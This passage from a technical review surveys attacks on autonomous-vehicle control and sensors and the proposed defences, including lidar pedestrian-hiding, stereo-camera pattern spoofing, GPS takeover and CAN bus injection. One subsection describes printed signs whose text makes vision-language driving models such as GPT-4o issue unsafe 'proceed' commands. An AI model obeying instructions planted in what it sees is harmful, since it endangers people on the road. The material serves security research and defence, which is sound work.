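| 0.07 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

CARRL completed the turn in about 96 per cent of runs at the two smaller sizes, but in only 61 per cent at 0.07. Its protection seems to drop sharply somewhere between 0.05 and 0.07, beyond which collisions become about nine times as frequent. It also did best in lighter and heavier traffic, and in light traffic its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points above the best alternative's.

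Wei and colleagues then removed the limit on strikes, so the attacker could interfere at every step. They compared CARRL with a copy of the method that had trained against this kind of continuous attack. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8 points lower, but its success rate was also 6.5 points lower. If these are percentage points, as elsewhere in the study, the share of runs in which the car neither crashed nor finished the turn was about 33 percentage points higher for CARRL. This outcome is much better than a crash, but it would suit an attacker who wants to block a junction.

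The copy trained on continuous attacks crashed more often than CARRL even when there were no attacks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to too little normal driving in its training.

### IGCARL: an attacker with no limit on strikes

IGCARL uses the same manoeuvre and a similar attacker, but the attacker may falsify the observation at every step. If each strike is the same size, the attacker can use up to six times the energy of CARRL's five strikes.

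The driver learns under two constraints. The first limits how far a false observation may change its acceleration, much like CARRL's penalty. The second requires the driver to choose accelerations with a low estimated chance of a crash when the observation is true. This estimate comes from the attacker, which learns it to plan its attacks. The second constraint is meant to keep the driver from learning behavior in training that would make it perform worse in normal traffic.

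| Largest change to any input | SAC-Lag: turns completed | DARRL: turns completed | IGCARL: turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 16.8% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Against the weakest attack, IGCARL did slightly worse than both alternatives and worse than plain SAC, so the extra training did not help. The reported 27.9 per cent improvement at 0.05 is relative to DARRL's rate and equals 19 percentage points.

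IGCARL completed more turns with an attack budget of 0.05 than with one of 0.03, another case in which a larger budget seems to have weakened the attacker. Unless the researchers trained a separate driver for each budget, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed attacks that worked at 0.03, so the driver's true success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5 per cent. DARRL's results show the same pattern.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* also measured how strongly each policy reacts to small changes in a single observation. Among the older methods, TD3 reacted least, so this test alone would have made it look robust, yet it completed only 3 to 5 per cent of turns under the two stronger attacks. The trained attacker caused failures over several steps, each of which changed the car's acceleration only a little.

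### The Path Correction System: a correction that switches on under attack

Adversarial training can also make a driver worse at ordinary driving. In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2023) retrained an image-based driver while an attacker disturbed its steering on a simulated motorway. The retrained driver followed its path more accurately under attack but less accurately when there was little or no attack, because it had overfitted to the attacks.

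The training already mixed attacks of many sizes, with budgets from zero up to the driver's own steering adjustment. In a longer account of the work, Wu and colleagues say that changing the share of attack-free runs eases the problem without solving it. They had more success with a progressive neural network, which keeps the original driver intact and adds a second part trained on attacks. This preserved normal driving and did better under attack than retraining alone. But the system has to switch between the parts at the right time, and in these tests the switch depended on the attack budget, which would be unknown in a real car.

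The Path Correction System, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces that knowledge with a detector. An ordinary feedback controller always steers the car. The detector uses a simple model of the car's motion to look for signs of an attack and switches on a correction, learned through adversarial training, when it finds them. The design combines the strengths that modular and learned drivers showed in the earlier comparison.

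The detector's task is easier than that of the residual alarms discussed earlier, because the feedback controller can probably handle any attack too small to detect. The combination of controller and detector fails only if some attacks are large enough to overwhelm the controller but too small to trigger the detector.

In the best case, the system reduced the car's deviation from its path under attack by 78 per cent on the simulated motorway from the earlier comparison. This would shrink a deviation of one metre to 22 centimetres, which may or may not keep the car clear of the one beside it, because the figure measures path error and not collisions.

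There is little time to detect and correct an attack. In the earlier tests, the fastest attack on the modular driver caused a collision in 0.9 seconds. The simulated steering builds up gradually, so a constant disturbance reaches 27 per cent of its full size after three steps (0.3 seconds) and 41 per cent after five (0.5 seconds). If a detector waits half a second for more evidence, the car is already turning and, in the fastest cases, less than half a second remains to correct it.

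False alarms also matter, and Wu and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a trade-off with passenger comfort. At ten steps a second, even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per step would switch on the correction about every ten seconds. Each time, a policy trained to counter attacks would briefly add steering to a car that is not under attack.

### Cancelling a false acceleration

A defence can also try to cancel an attack directly. *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (Vyas and Dey, 2025) simulates an electric car that follows another at a set distance. The follower measures the gap itself and receives the leader's acceleration by radio. The attacker falsifies the radio message and the battery current reading. Strictly, these are perception attacks, but the software adds the received acceleration directly to its command,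 so falsifying it has the same effect as tampering with the command.

When the car's motion differs from a model's prediction, a policy trained by reinforcement learning adds an acceleration correction of up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction. In the main test, the attacker added a constant 10 metres per second squared to the message and lowered the current reading by 2 amperes. The gap to the leader became unsafe without the correction but stayed close to normal with it.

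Vyas and Dey then raised each false signal separately. The defence kept a safe gap up to a false acceleration of 15 metres per second squared, or a false current of 40 amperes. Their formulas suggest that these limits are equivalent. The battery's power is its voltage times its current, and the simulation converts every 10 watts into a requested acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. At 3.75 volts, typical for a lithium-ion cell, 40 amperes is 150 watts, which corresponds to 15 metres per second squared. The two effects add up, so an attacker who used both channels should reach the limit with about half of each false signal. The 2 amperes in the main test corresponded to less than 1 metre per second squared, so almost all of the false input in that test came from the radio message.

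The formulas also show that between 10 and 15 metres per second squared, the correction is at its maximum and the ordinary distance controller has to absorb the rest. At 15, the rest is 5 metres per second squared, and the car settles about 7 metres closer to the leader than intended. At 60 kilometres per hour the intended gap is 15 metres, which leaves enough room. Below about 13 kilometres per hour the intended gap is 7 metres or less and a sustained attack of this size would cause a collision, so the limit of 15 depends on the cars' speed.

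No ordinary car accelerates at 15 metres per second squared, so software could reject such a message without any learning. Smaller, believable values are harder to deal with, and the defence recognises them by using a model of the leader to work out what it should be doing. If the leader brakes for a reason the model doesn't account for, a true message could look like an attack, and the correction might counteract the braking.

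### Estimating and cancelling a false steering command

An observer is software that infers a quantity no sensor measures, such as the attack signal itself. *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles Under False Data Injection* (2025) applies this approach to a car's sideways motion.

In the bicycle model, the turning rate $\omega$ reveals the steering angle that the car actually applied. Subtracting the command $u$ that the software sent leaves the attack:

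$$a = \frac{L}{v}\,\omega - u .$$

Real readings are noisy, so the observer moves its estimate $\hat a$ gradually towards this value, with $\dot{\hat a} = (a-\hat a)/\tau$. The software subtracts $\hat a$ from its next command. The uncorrected part of a constant attack then shrinks by 63 per cent every $\tau$ seconds.

Without an observer, a steering bias of one degree held the hatchback 42 centimetres off centre. With an observer and $\tau = 0.2$ seconds, the same bias moves the car at most 6 centimetres, and the car then returns to the centre. An attacker can double this by waiting until the observer has settled and then reversing the bias, because the observer's correction for the old bias then adds to the new one. The resulting 11 centimetres is the most any attack limited to one degree can achieve. In this linear model, the largest bias the car can withstand without leaving its lane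 rises from 2 degrees to about 7.6, although at 60 kilometres per hour the tyres would lose their grip at a much smaller bias than that.

The method depends on an accurate turning-rate reading. If an attacker shifts the reading by 5.7 degrees per second, the observer wrongly infers a one-degree steering attack and steers against it. The car ends up 42 centimetres off centre, just as if the attacker had tampered with the steering itself. A slow observer limits sudden errors of this kind but also reacts more slowly to real attacks.

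### Rules and detectors for false camera images

Some protection against misleading images comes from parts of the driving software that nobody designed as a defence. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* found that rules and feedback control had blocked its steering attacks. In a more severe test, the researchers bypassed the network and fixed its predicted direction at a constant left turn. The two agents, NEAT and TCP, still kept the car in its lane. This is stronger evidence than a failed adversarial patch because it doesn't depend on how well the attacker designed the image. However, the test covered only one false direction in a few places, and NEAT did leave its lane under a different attack.

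*AD²*, the 2026 study that varied the interval between false images, also proposes a detector for camera attacks. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal images, at 20 images a second, would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Requiring three flagged images in a row would cut that to about one every 14 hours, provided the errors are independent. But an attacker who falsifies only one image in four, or one in eleven, never produces three in a row. To catch that attacker, the detector has to count suspicious images over a longer window, so the car travels further before the attack is detected.

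The driving system also needs a way to respond once it detects an attack. A car with other sensors can ignore the camera for a while, but one that relies on cameras alone may have to stop, so an attacker could halt traffic by triggering the detector.

### How hard the tests were

A defence can look strong because the attacker did not adapt to it. The attackers in the CARRL and IGCARL tests had an advantage in adapting because they calculated their false observations from the driver's own network. But a trained attacker can still be weak, as IGCARL's results at 0.03 and 0.05 suggest, and neither study used the guided attacker that had doubled one policy's collision rate at the same kind of junction. Vyas and Dey used constant false signals that did not respond to the defence. A demanding test of the Path Correction System would retrain the attacker against the complete system, so it could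 learn to stay just below the detector's threshold or trigger the correction at a bad moment.

The figures for older methods also vary between studies. Without an attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5 per cent of runs in the IGCARL study and 18.3 per cent in the CARRL study. At a strike size of 0.05, it crashed in 32 per cent of runs when the attacker could strike at every step, but in 58 per cent when it could strike only five times. The attacker with more strikes should do at least as much harm, so the difference must come from how the researchers trained the drivers or the attackers. Any new method's advantage over DARRL is therefore uncertain by tens of percentage points. The CARRL study didn't compare CARRL with IGCARL, and the two studies' separate results can't establish which method is better.

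Few of the tests went beyond the attacks used in training. CARRL's continuous attack did, by allowing 30 strikes instead of five. IGCARL's test of small changes capped the overall length of the change at up to 0.1, while the largest training attack changed each input by up to 0.05. These limits are not directly comparable, because a change of 0.05 to each of 20 inputs has an overall length of 0.22.

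The more robust drivers were slower in normal traffic. CARRL averaged 11.0 metres per second without an attack, 15 per cent less than PPO, while IGCARL was only 4 per cent slower than the fastest driver in its study. A slower car has more time to react, so part of CARRL's advantage may come simply from driving more slowly, which any driver could do. Testing a PPO driver held to CARRL's speed would have shown how much.

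Without an attack, CARRL had no collisions in 2,500 left turns (500 runs for each of five trained drivers). Even this is little evidence of everyday safety, because it is still compatible with a true rate of one crash in about 830 left turns.

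## Experiments that deceive real sensors

Most of the simulated attackers wrote false numbers or pixels straight into the driving software. An attacker outside a real car has to use light, radio waves or sound to make the sensors produce the false data. The signal has to be strong enough, come from the right direction and sometimes arrive at exactly the right moment, while the car drives past.

Strength falls quickly with distance. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, approximate the intensity of a lamp's light at a camera as

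$$I \propto \frac{P\,g(\theta)}{r^2},$$

where $P$ is the lamp's power, $r$ its distance from the camera, and $g(\theta)$ a factor that shrinks as the aim moves off target by an angle $\theta$. At twice the distance, the attacker needs four times the power for the same intensity. A moving car also limits the time available. At 60 kilometres per hour, it covers the last 10 metres before a roadside device in 0.6 seconds.

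### Patterns that give a camera the wrong distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, which see the same object at slightly different places in their images. Software matches points between the two images and calculates the distance $Z$ from the shift $d$ between them:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $B$ is the spacing of the lenses and $f$ their focal length in pixels. If the spacing is 10 centimetres and the focal length 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 10 pixels. A matching error of 5 pixels puts the object at 20 metres or at 6.7 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

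Stereo systems can misjudge the distance to stripes and checkerboards because every repeat looks like a match. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to control the distance that stereo systems report. On one popular commercial camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness to traditional matching algorithms.

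In a test with a real vehicle, an attack lasting half a second, or ten images at 20 images a second, triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, so that part of it seemed closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed that the attack could work at up to 40 kilometres per hour, but they did this in the CARLA simulator.

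Making an obstacle seem farther away is more dangerous but takes longer. Suppose a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour would normally notice a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and needs about 8 metres to stop. The attacker has to maintain the false distance for almost three seconds, six times as long as the attack that caused the braking.

Existing defences didn't stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new one that uses the matching scores to detect and suppress false distances. When a pattern repeats, several positions match almost equally well, which is a sign that the distance is unreliable. This defence would be useful even without attackers, because fences and other regular structures can cause the same errors. But a car that discards a doubtful distance still needs another way to judge how far away the obstacle is.

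In *DoubleStar* (2021), a stereo system wrongly matched two separate light sources as one object and reported an obstacle close to the camera where there was none. Cars with a single camera have to infer distance from perspective, and *π-Jack* exploited this to increase the average distance error by more than 14 metres. In its driving simulations, the attack caused sudden braking and collisions.

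An attacker who can touch the car could scratch a camera lens instead of using a projector. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera shifted the estimated distance, even though the other lens was clean. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked removing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the error larger, and adversarial training failed once the researchers redesigned the scratch to fool the retrained network. The study suggests inspecting the optics rather than checking the estimated distances.

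*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a related attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. In this perspective-shift attack, which works on both cameras and lidar, the attacker places tape over the sensor. Once the tape is in place, power, aim and time in view no longer limit the attacker. If the tape shifted the apparent lane position by a constant amount, the effect would resemble the false reading that held the hatchback half a metre off centre.

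### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one image, so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. This is called high dynamic range, or HDR, imaging, and it assumes that the lighting doesn't change between exposures. Domeke and colleagues broke this assumption with a pulsing lamp. If exposure $b$ lasts for the interval $W_b$, and $p(t)$ is the lamp's brightness at time $t$ as a fraction of its maximum, the added light is proportional to

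$$Q_b = I \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt .$$

The attack works when $Q_b$ differs enough between exposures to disrupt their merging. The attacker doesn't have to synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera, because long exposures are generally more likely than short ones to catch the pulses.

The effect depended strongly on the camera. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80 per cent darker than under a steady light of equal brightness, and a quarter were at least that much darker than under a randomly flashing light. A home security camera lost about a third of its frames in both comparisons. Some other cameras produced brighter images instead. On a camera that doesn't merge exposures, more than a quarter of the frames darkened by at least half, so flashing light degrades some images even without the HDR weakness.

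Distance and daylight weaken the attack on the camera. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. At night, from 4 metres away, a tenfold increase in lamp power raised the darkening from 15 to 80 per cent. In daylight, the lamp instead brightened the image slightly, by 0.7 per cent at the lower power and 3.5 per cent at the higher.

Domeke and colleagues also tested the camera unit that runs openpilot, the driver-assistance system from the earlier simulations. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres in front of it. Without the attack, the display showed a blocked path when an object was in the way. During the attack, it showed neither a blocked path nor a clear one. The part of the image showing a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 per cent of frames, while a road sign and a pedestrian became brighter and were surrounded by glare.

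Because the car never moved, the test can't show whether it would have braked, continued or handed control to the driver. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car covers 3 metres in 0.18 seconds, so it would be within that range of a roadside lamp only very briefly. A lamp on the vehicle ahead could stay in view longer, but cars follow each other that closely only in slow traffic.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that is unexpectedly bright. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a genuine one. The typical brightness error fell from 60 to 13 per cent. However, the attack always corrupted only the longest of the three exposures. The unoptimised software also added 109 milliseconds per image, more than twice the time available at 20 images a second.

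### Signs that a language model obeys

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and describe their decisions in words. These models can read, so an attacker can give them instructions on a printed sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for combinations of wording, colour, size and position that would make a model choose the attacker's command. They assumed an attacker who could query the model and knew its instructions but had no access to its internals.

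With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded in 82 per cent of images from DriveLM, a driving system that reasons through questions and answers. The rate was the same on images the search had not used, which suggests that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see. A sign with a simple command didn't always work. In one scene, a sign had no effect until the researchers changed its colours and kept the same wording.

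They then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another one. The correct command was to stop.

| Model | Wrong command without a sign | With a sign on the obstacle | With a sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The percentages come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, so they measure how often the model gave a wrong command, not how often the robot crashed. A separate emergency brake might have stopped the vehicle despite a wrong command.

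A sign uses no power and can stay in place indefinitely. Its effect comes from its meaning, so it doesn't have to be a subtle change to the image. GUARDIAN and similar filters are designed for small changes to every pixel and don't cover it. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text, training models to resist instructions on signs, and adapting proofs designed for adversarial patches, but tested none of these. A car that has to obey road signs can't filter out all text.

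### Lidar: adding and removing objects

A lidar measures distance by timing reflections, so a counterfeit pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds early makes a point appear 1.5 metres closer. To build a false object from such points, the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each moment and time the pulses to match. Hiding an object can be simpler, because the attacker can flood the receiver with strong pulses until the genuine reflections are lost among random points.

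Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that adding points didn't by itself produce a false obstacle, because the neural network that detected objects ignored them. When they optimised the arrangement of the points, about 75 per cent of their attacks succeeded. In simulations based on these results, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a stationary one from setting off.

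For several years, real experiments took place in near-laboratory conditions. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier physical tests, in which the maximum range was 15 metres and the target never approached faster than 5 kilometres per hour.

A 2024 study led by Takami Sato tested nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both early and later generations, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that need to predict it. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a changing gap and accepting only reflections with the same gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, not for security.

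In their 2025 experiments, Sato and colleagues tracked a car from 110 metres away as it approached at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the road from the car's lidar. A human drove the car while the researchers recorded what its object detector found. The table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour for two newer lidars.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
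|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The braking distance at this speed is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time. The attack on the lidar without fingerprinting therefore hid the pedestrian until it was too late to stop.

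The evidence that the attack works on the fingerprinted lidar is much weaker at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the lidar's detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. If success means that the detector reported no pedestrian, the attack made no difference at that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses, and they expect better equipment to make the attack more successful.

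The car's speed made little difference to the attack, partly because the device hardly has to turn to follow a distant car that is driving almost straight towards it. If the device is 2 metres to the side of the car's path, it has to turn by only 0.16 degrees a second when the car is 110 metres away, and by about 5 degrees a second at 20 metres. Aiming accurately is harder at long range, because a beam 60 centimetres wide misses a target 110 metres away if the aim is off by more than about 0.16 degrees. The experiments used a straight, flat road, and the device adjusted its aim only horizontally.

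Heat also limits the attack. The attacker's pulses have to be stronger than the genuine reflections, but a laser that fires too often overheats and loses power. Against the fingerprinted lidars, Sato and colleagues stopped firing the laser whenever the lidar was pointed away from the pedestrian. An attacker covering only a small part of the lidar's view can leave the laser off for 97 per cent of each scan. On one lidar, the attack removed 96 per cent of points across a 20-degree section, but only 38 per cent across a 60-degree section.

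Defenders also have limited power, because a more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, which could make the lidar unsafe for people's eyes or shorten its range. Sato and colleagues still recommend stronger randomisation, along with a check for the random-looking points that jamming leaves behind. A car that detects these points could slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) presents a method that aims to recover the scene. A jammed point cloud contains almost no usable structure, so the method uses the full waveform that the receiver records before the lidar reduces it to points.

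### Lidar: false positions and passive objects

Many cars also use lidar to locate themselves by comparing each scan with a map or with earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this process on a moving vehicle and caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width, in three localisation algorithms. It targeted places where scan matching is most vulnerable.

Lidar spoofing used to be harder on busy streets with many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by moving the false points over time so that scan matching calculates a false motion. The paper also presents a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with dead reckoning, which calculates the car's movement from its inertial sensors. This defence detected the attacks and reduced the resulting drift. Dead reckoning is accurate over short periods and doesn't depend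 on light, but its errors grow with time, so it is less suited to exposing a very slow drift.

Other lidar attacks need no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to make objects appear or disappear. A mirror redirects the lidar's own pulses, so the reflections have genuine timing and would pass a fingerprint check. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defence against mirror attacks. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows in the point cloud at distances of 1 to 14 metres, and their validation step stopped the attack in every test.

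### Radar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors

Automotive radar sends a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily, and calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing signal and its echo. Because the echo travels out and back, its strength falls with the fourth power of distance for a small object, while the strength of a signal sent directly by an attacker falls only with the square. The attacker therefore needs little power, but has to imitate the radar's signal closely.

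In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2024) built a device that works out a radar's settings while the radar is running. They could then add false objects, hide real ones or change an object's apparent position. Earlier attacks mostly required the attacker to know the settings beforehand, and had only added objects. The experiments used a prototype radar, so they don't show how a car that also has cameras would respond. A radar that changed its settings unpredictably would force the attacker to keep re-estimating them, much as random timing does for lidar.

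Satellite signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The attacker's main difficulty is taking over the receiver without causing a noticeable jump in its reported position. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes such a takeover of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. As the false position drifted to one side, the crew or autopilot corrected the course and steered the yacht to the other.

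The yacht's navigation system could have mistaken the drift for a slowly changing ocean current. The attack is therefore a physical example of the stealthy attacks described in theory, which are disguised as natural disturbances. Bhatti and Humphreys also designed a detector that compares the measured position with the position predicted from the ship's motion. They chose the detector's sampling interval to make it harder for the ship to leave its safe corridor unnoticed.

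A car has more ways than a ship to check its position. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues studied a system that combines satellite positioning with lidar and inertial data. They found that an attacker can wait until the other sensors' data becomes less certain, and the software relies more on the satellite position, before sending false satellite positions. They tested this on recorded drives with simulated false positions. With the best settings, two-minute attacks moved the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of cases. A car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 2 kilometres in two minutes, so the transmitter would have to follow it.

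Sound can disturb gyroscopes, the inertial sensors that measure rotation. A small gyroscope contains a vibrating structure, and a loud tone at the structure's natural frequency makes the gyroscope report rotation that isn't happening. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) found such frequencies in 7 of the 15 types of gyroscope they tested. One drone with a vulnerable gyroscope crashed in all 20 trials, but another drone, also with a vulnerable gyroscope, didn't crash.

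The loudspeaker was about 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. Sound intensity follows the same inverse-square rule as light, so an attacker 10 metres away would need 10,000 times the acoustic power for the same effect, even without any shielding from a car's body. A car is also less sensitive to gyroscope errors than a drone, which needs constant gyroscope readings to stay upright.

### Whether a deceived sensor causes an accident

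Many of these experiments measured the output of a sensor or detector. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that such results are weak evidence of whether an attack would cause an accident. The study tested three published attacks, designed to hide stop signs from cameras, in a complete simulated driving system with four different object detectors. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign.

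Tracking is one reason an attack's success rate against the detector can differ from its success rate against the car, which sees a sign many times as it approaches. Suppose a stop sign is in view for 60 images and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of hiding it in each one. The chance of hiding it in all 60 is about 1 in 550, so a car that reacts to a single detection will almost always stop. But if the tracker requires three detections in a row before it reports a sign, the attack succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

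The attacks' developers also hadn't optimised them for how large a sign appears while the car still has time to brake, and had ignored the car's motion. The 2023 study corrected both flaws in a new attack called SysAdv, which made the simulated car run the sign much more often. The objection therefore shows that detector tests are a poor measure of danger, not that complete systems are safe.

Combining several sensors can also stop an attack. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier lidar attacks failed against software that also used a camera. The researchers then placed the false points along the same line of sight as a real object. Because the camera detected an object in that direction, the software accepted the wrong distance.

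How much protection multiple sensors provide depends on which one the attacker reaches. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in vehicles with several sensors, and that the lidar was critical to security. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly found that hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the combined result and the attacker keeps the object hidden almost continuously until the car is close. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates an attacker who avoids disagreement between the sensors by showing the same false object to both camera and lidar.

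Later experiments with complete vehicles provide stronger evidence than detector tests. Sato and colleagues used a laser to attack a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. When the laser hid the car, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist and stayed there throughout the attack.

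In these tests, the vehicle drove at 5 kilometres per hour for the collision and 15 for the false wall, and it detected obstacles with lidar alone. The tests at 60 kilometres per hour covered detection but not the car's response. Sato and colleagues argue that the two results together show that a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. This is plausible for a vehicle that relies on a similar lidar, but a camera or radar could still detect the obstacle, which neither experiment tested.

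The evidence that attacks affect real vehicles is stronger for false obstacles than for hidden ones. The stereo-camera attack needed only half a second to cause emergency braking, because a driving system has to react quickly when something appears close ahead. A tracker that takes longer to confirm obstacles rejects more brief false ones but reacts later to real ones. An attacker who hides an object has to defeat the system for several seconds, and each image in which the attack fails gives the car another chance to brake.

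Attackers can also design attacks to fool the tracker. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on a vehicle looks different as the viewing angle changes, and the software misreads those changes as consistent movement. The false path persisted through tracking and caused unnecessary braking in recorded and simulated driving. Checking for consistency over time would offer little protection, because the false movement was designed to look consistent.

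### From power and distance to attack budgets

Some physical limits correspond closely to the budgets used in theory, and others don't.

| Physical limit | Closest budget in theory |
|---|---|
| Time for which the sensor is within range | number of attacked steps |
| Overheating of a lidar attacker's laser | a physical energy limit that renews with each scan |
| Number of sensors one device can track | number of compromised channels |
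| Tape, scratches, mirrors and signs | none on duration |

Time in view is the easiest to convert, because it directly limits the number of readings an attacker can falsify. In the pedestrian experiment, the car's distance from the pedestrian fell from 70 to 20 metres in three seconds. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 30 scans in that time. An attacker who follows in another vehicle avoids this limit.

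The overheating laser resembles a renewable energy budget, because each scan gives the attacker a new opportunity and resting the laser allows stronger pulses. But the budget limits the laser's heat, not the squared size of the false reading. Spreading the energy over a wider angle was also counterproductive, because each pulse has to exceed a threshold to replace a genuine reflection. By contrast, in the theory of energy budgets, spreading the energy usually increases the total push.

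Sato and colleagues' device follows only one lidar at a time, but that might be enough to hide an object from a vehicle with several. Lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so designers usually give each one its own area to cover. The interval method described earlier, which tolerates one false sensor out of three, works only if all three measure the same thing.

The pulsed-light measurements confirm that the attack signal is only loosely related to transmitter power. On the iPhone, the lamp's effect on image brightness fell by a factor of about five between 2 and 8 metres, although the inverse-square rule predicts a sixteenfold drop in received light. Raising the lamp from half to full power reduced the effect by more than a third. The camera adjusts its exposure and processes the image, so the response has to be measured for each camera model.

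A successful attack's signal can be very large in the units theorists use. Moving an obstacle 12 metres closer in ten images takes an attack energy of 1,440 square metres, while a false lane offset of half a metre over the same ten steps takes 2.5 square metres. The projector doesn't need hundreds of times more power to produce the larger error, because the size of the error depends mainly on how the projected pattern repeats.

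Plausibility checks are more likely than the attacker's available power to limit the size of a false reading. If an obstacle jumps 12 metres between two images taken a twentieth of a second apart, its apparent speed is 240 metres per second, and software could reject it. An attacker with precise enough control of the pattern could move the obstacle at a believable 20 metres per second, but covering the same distance would take 0.6 seconds. The check would still help a car that can use that time to consult another sensor.

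## Experiments that disturb steering, braking and throttle

An attacker who changes the steering, braking or throttle commands doesn't need the driving software to react to a false sensor reading. But these commands travel inside the car, where a roadside laser or loudspeaker can't easily reach them, so what the attacker can do depends mostly on how they gain access.

### Three routes to an actuator

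Most cars carry commands over a Controller Area Network (CAN), a pair of wires shared by dozens of small computers. Each message contains up to eight bytes of data and an identifier that shows what kind of data it is, but the standard provides no way to verify who sent it.

*SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 150 papers on attacking and defending these networks and distinguishes two kinds of access. A remote attacker takes over a computer already on the network, for example through its Bluetooth or mobile connection. A physical attacker attaches a device, which may take only a few moments at the diagnostic port or at wiring behind a bumper or headlight.

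Once on the network, the attacker can inject false commands or impersonate the genuine sender. After an injection, the genuine computer keeps transmitting, so the actuator receives both versions and the attack signal may switch on and off many times a second. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) explain in *CAN We Trust Your Results?* that in a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the genuine sender, then imitates it at the normal rate. The actuator then receives only the attacker's commands.

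An attacker can also act through the controllers between a command and the wheels. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that seems to have stopped turning, and stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Both rely on sensor readings that an attacker could falsify or block. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025), which describes work at the truck maker Scania, gives the example of a power-steering computer that stops reporting the steering angle, so that stability control no longer works properly. Strictly speaking, these are perception attacks, but they change the braking after the driving software has chosen it. The attacker needs access to the network or the sensor.

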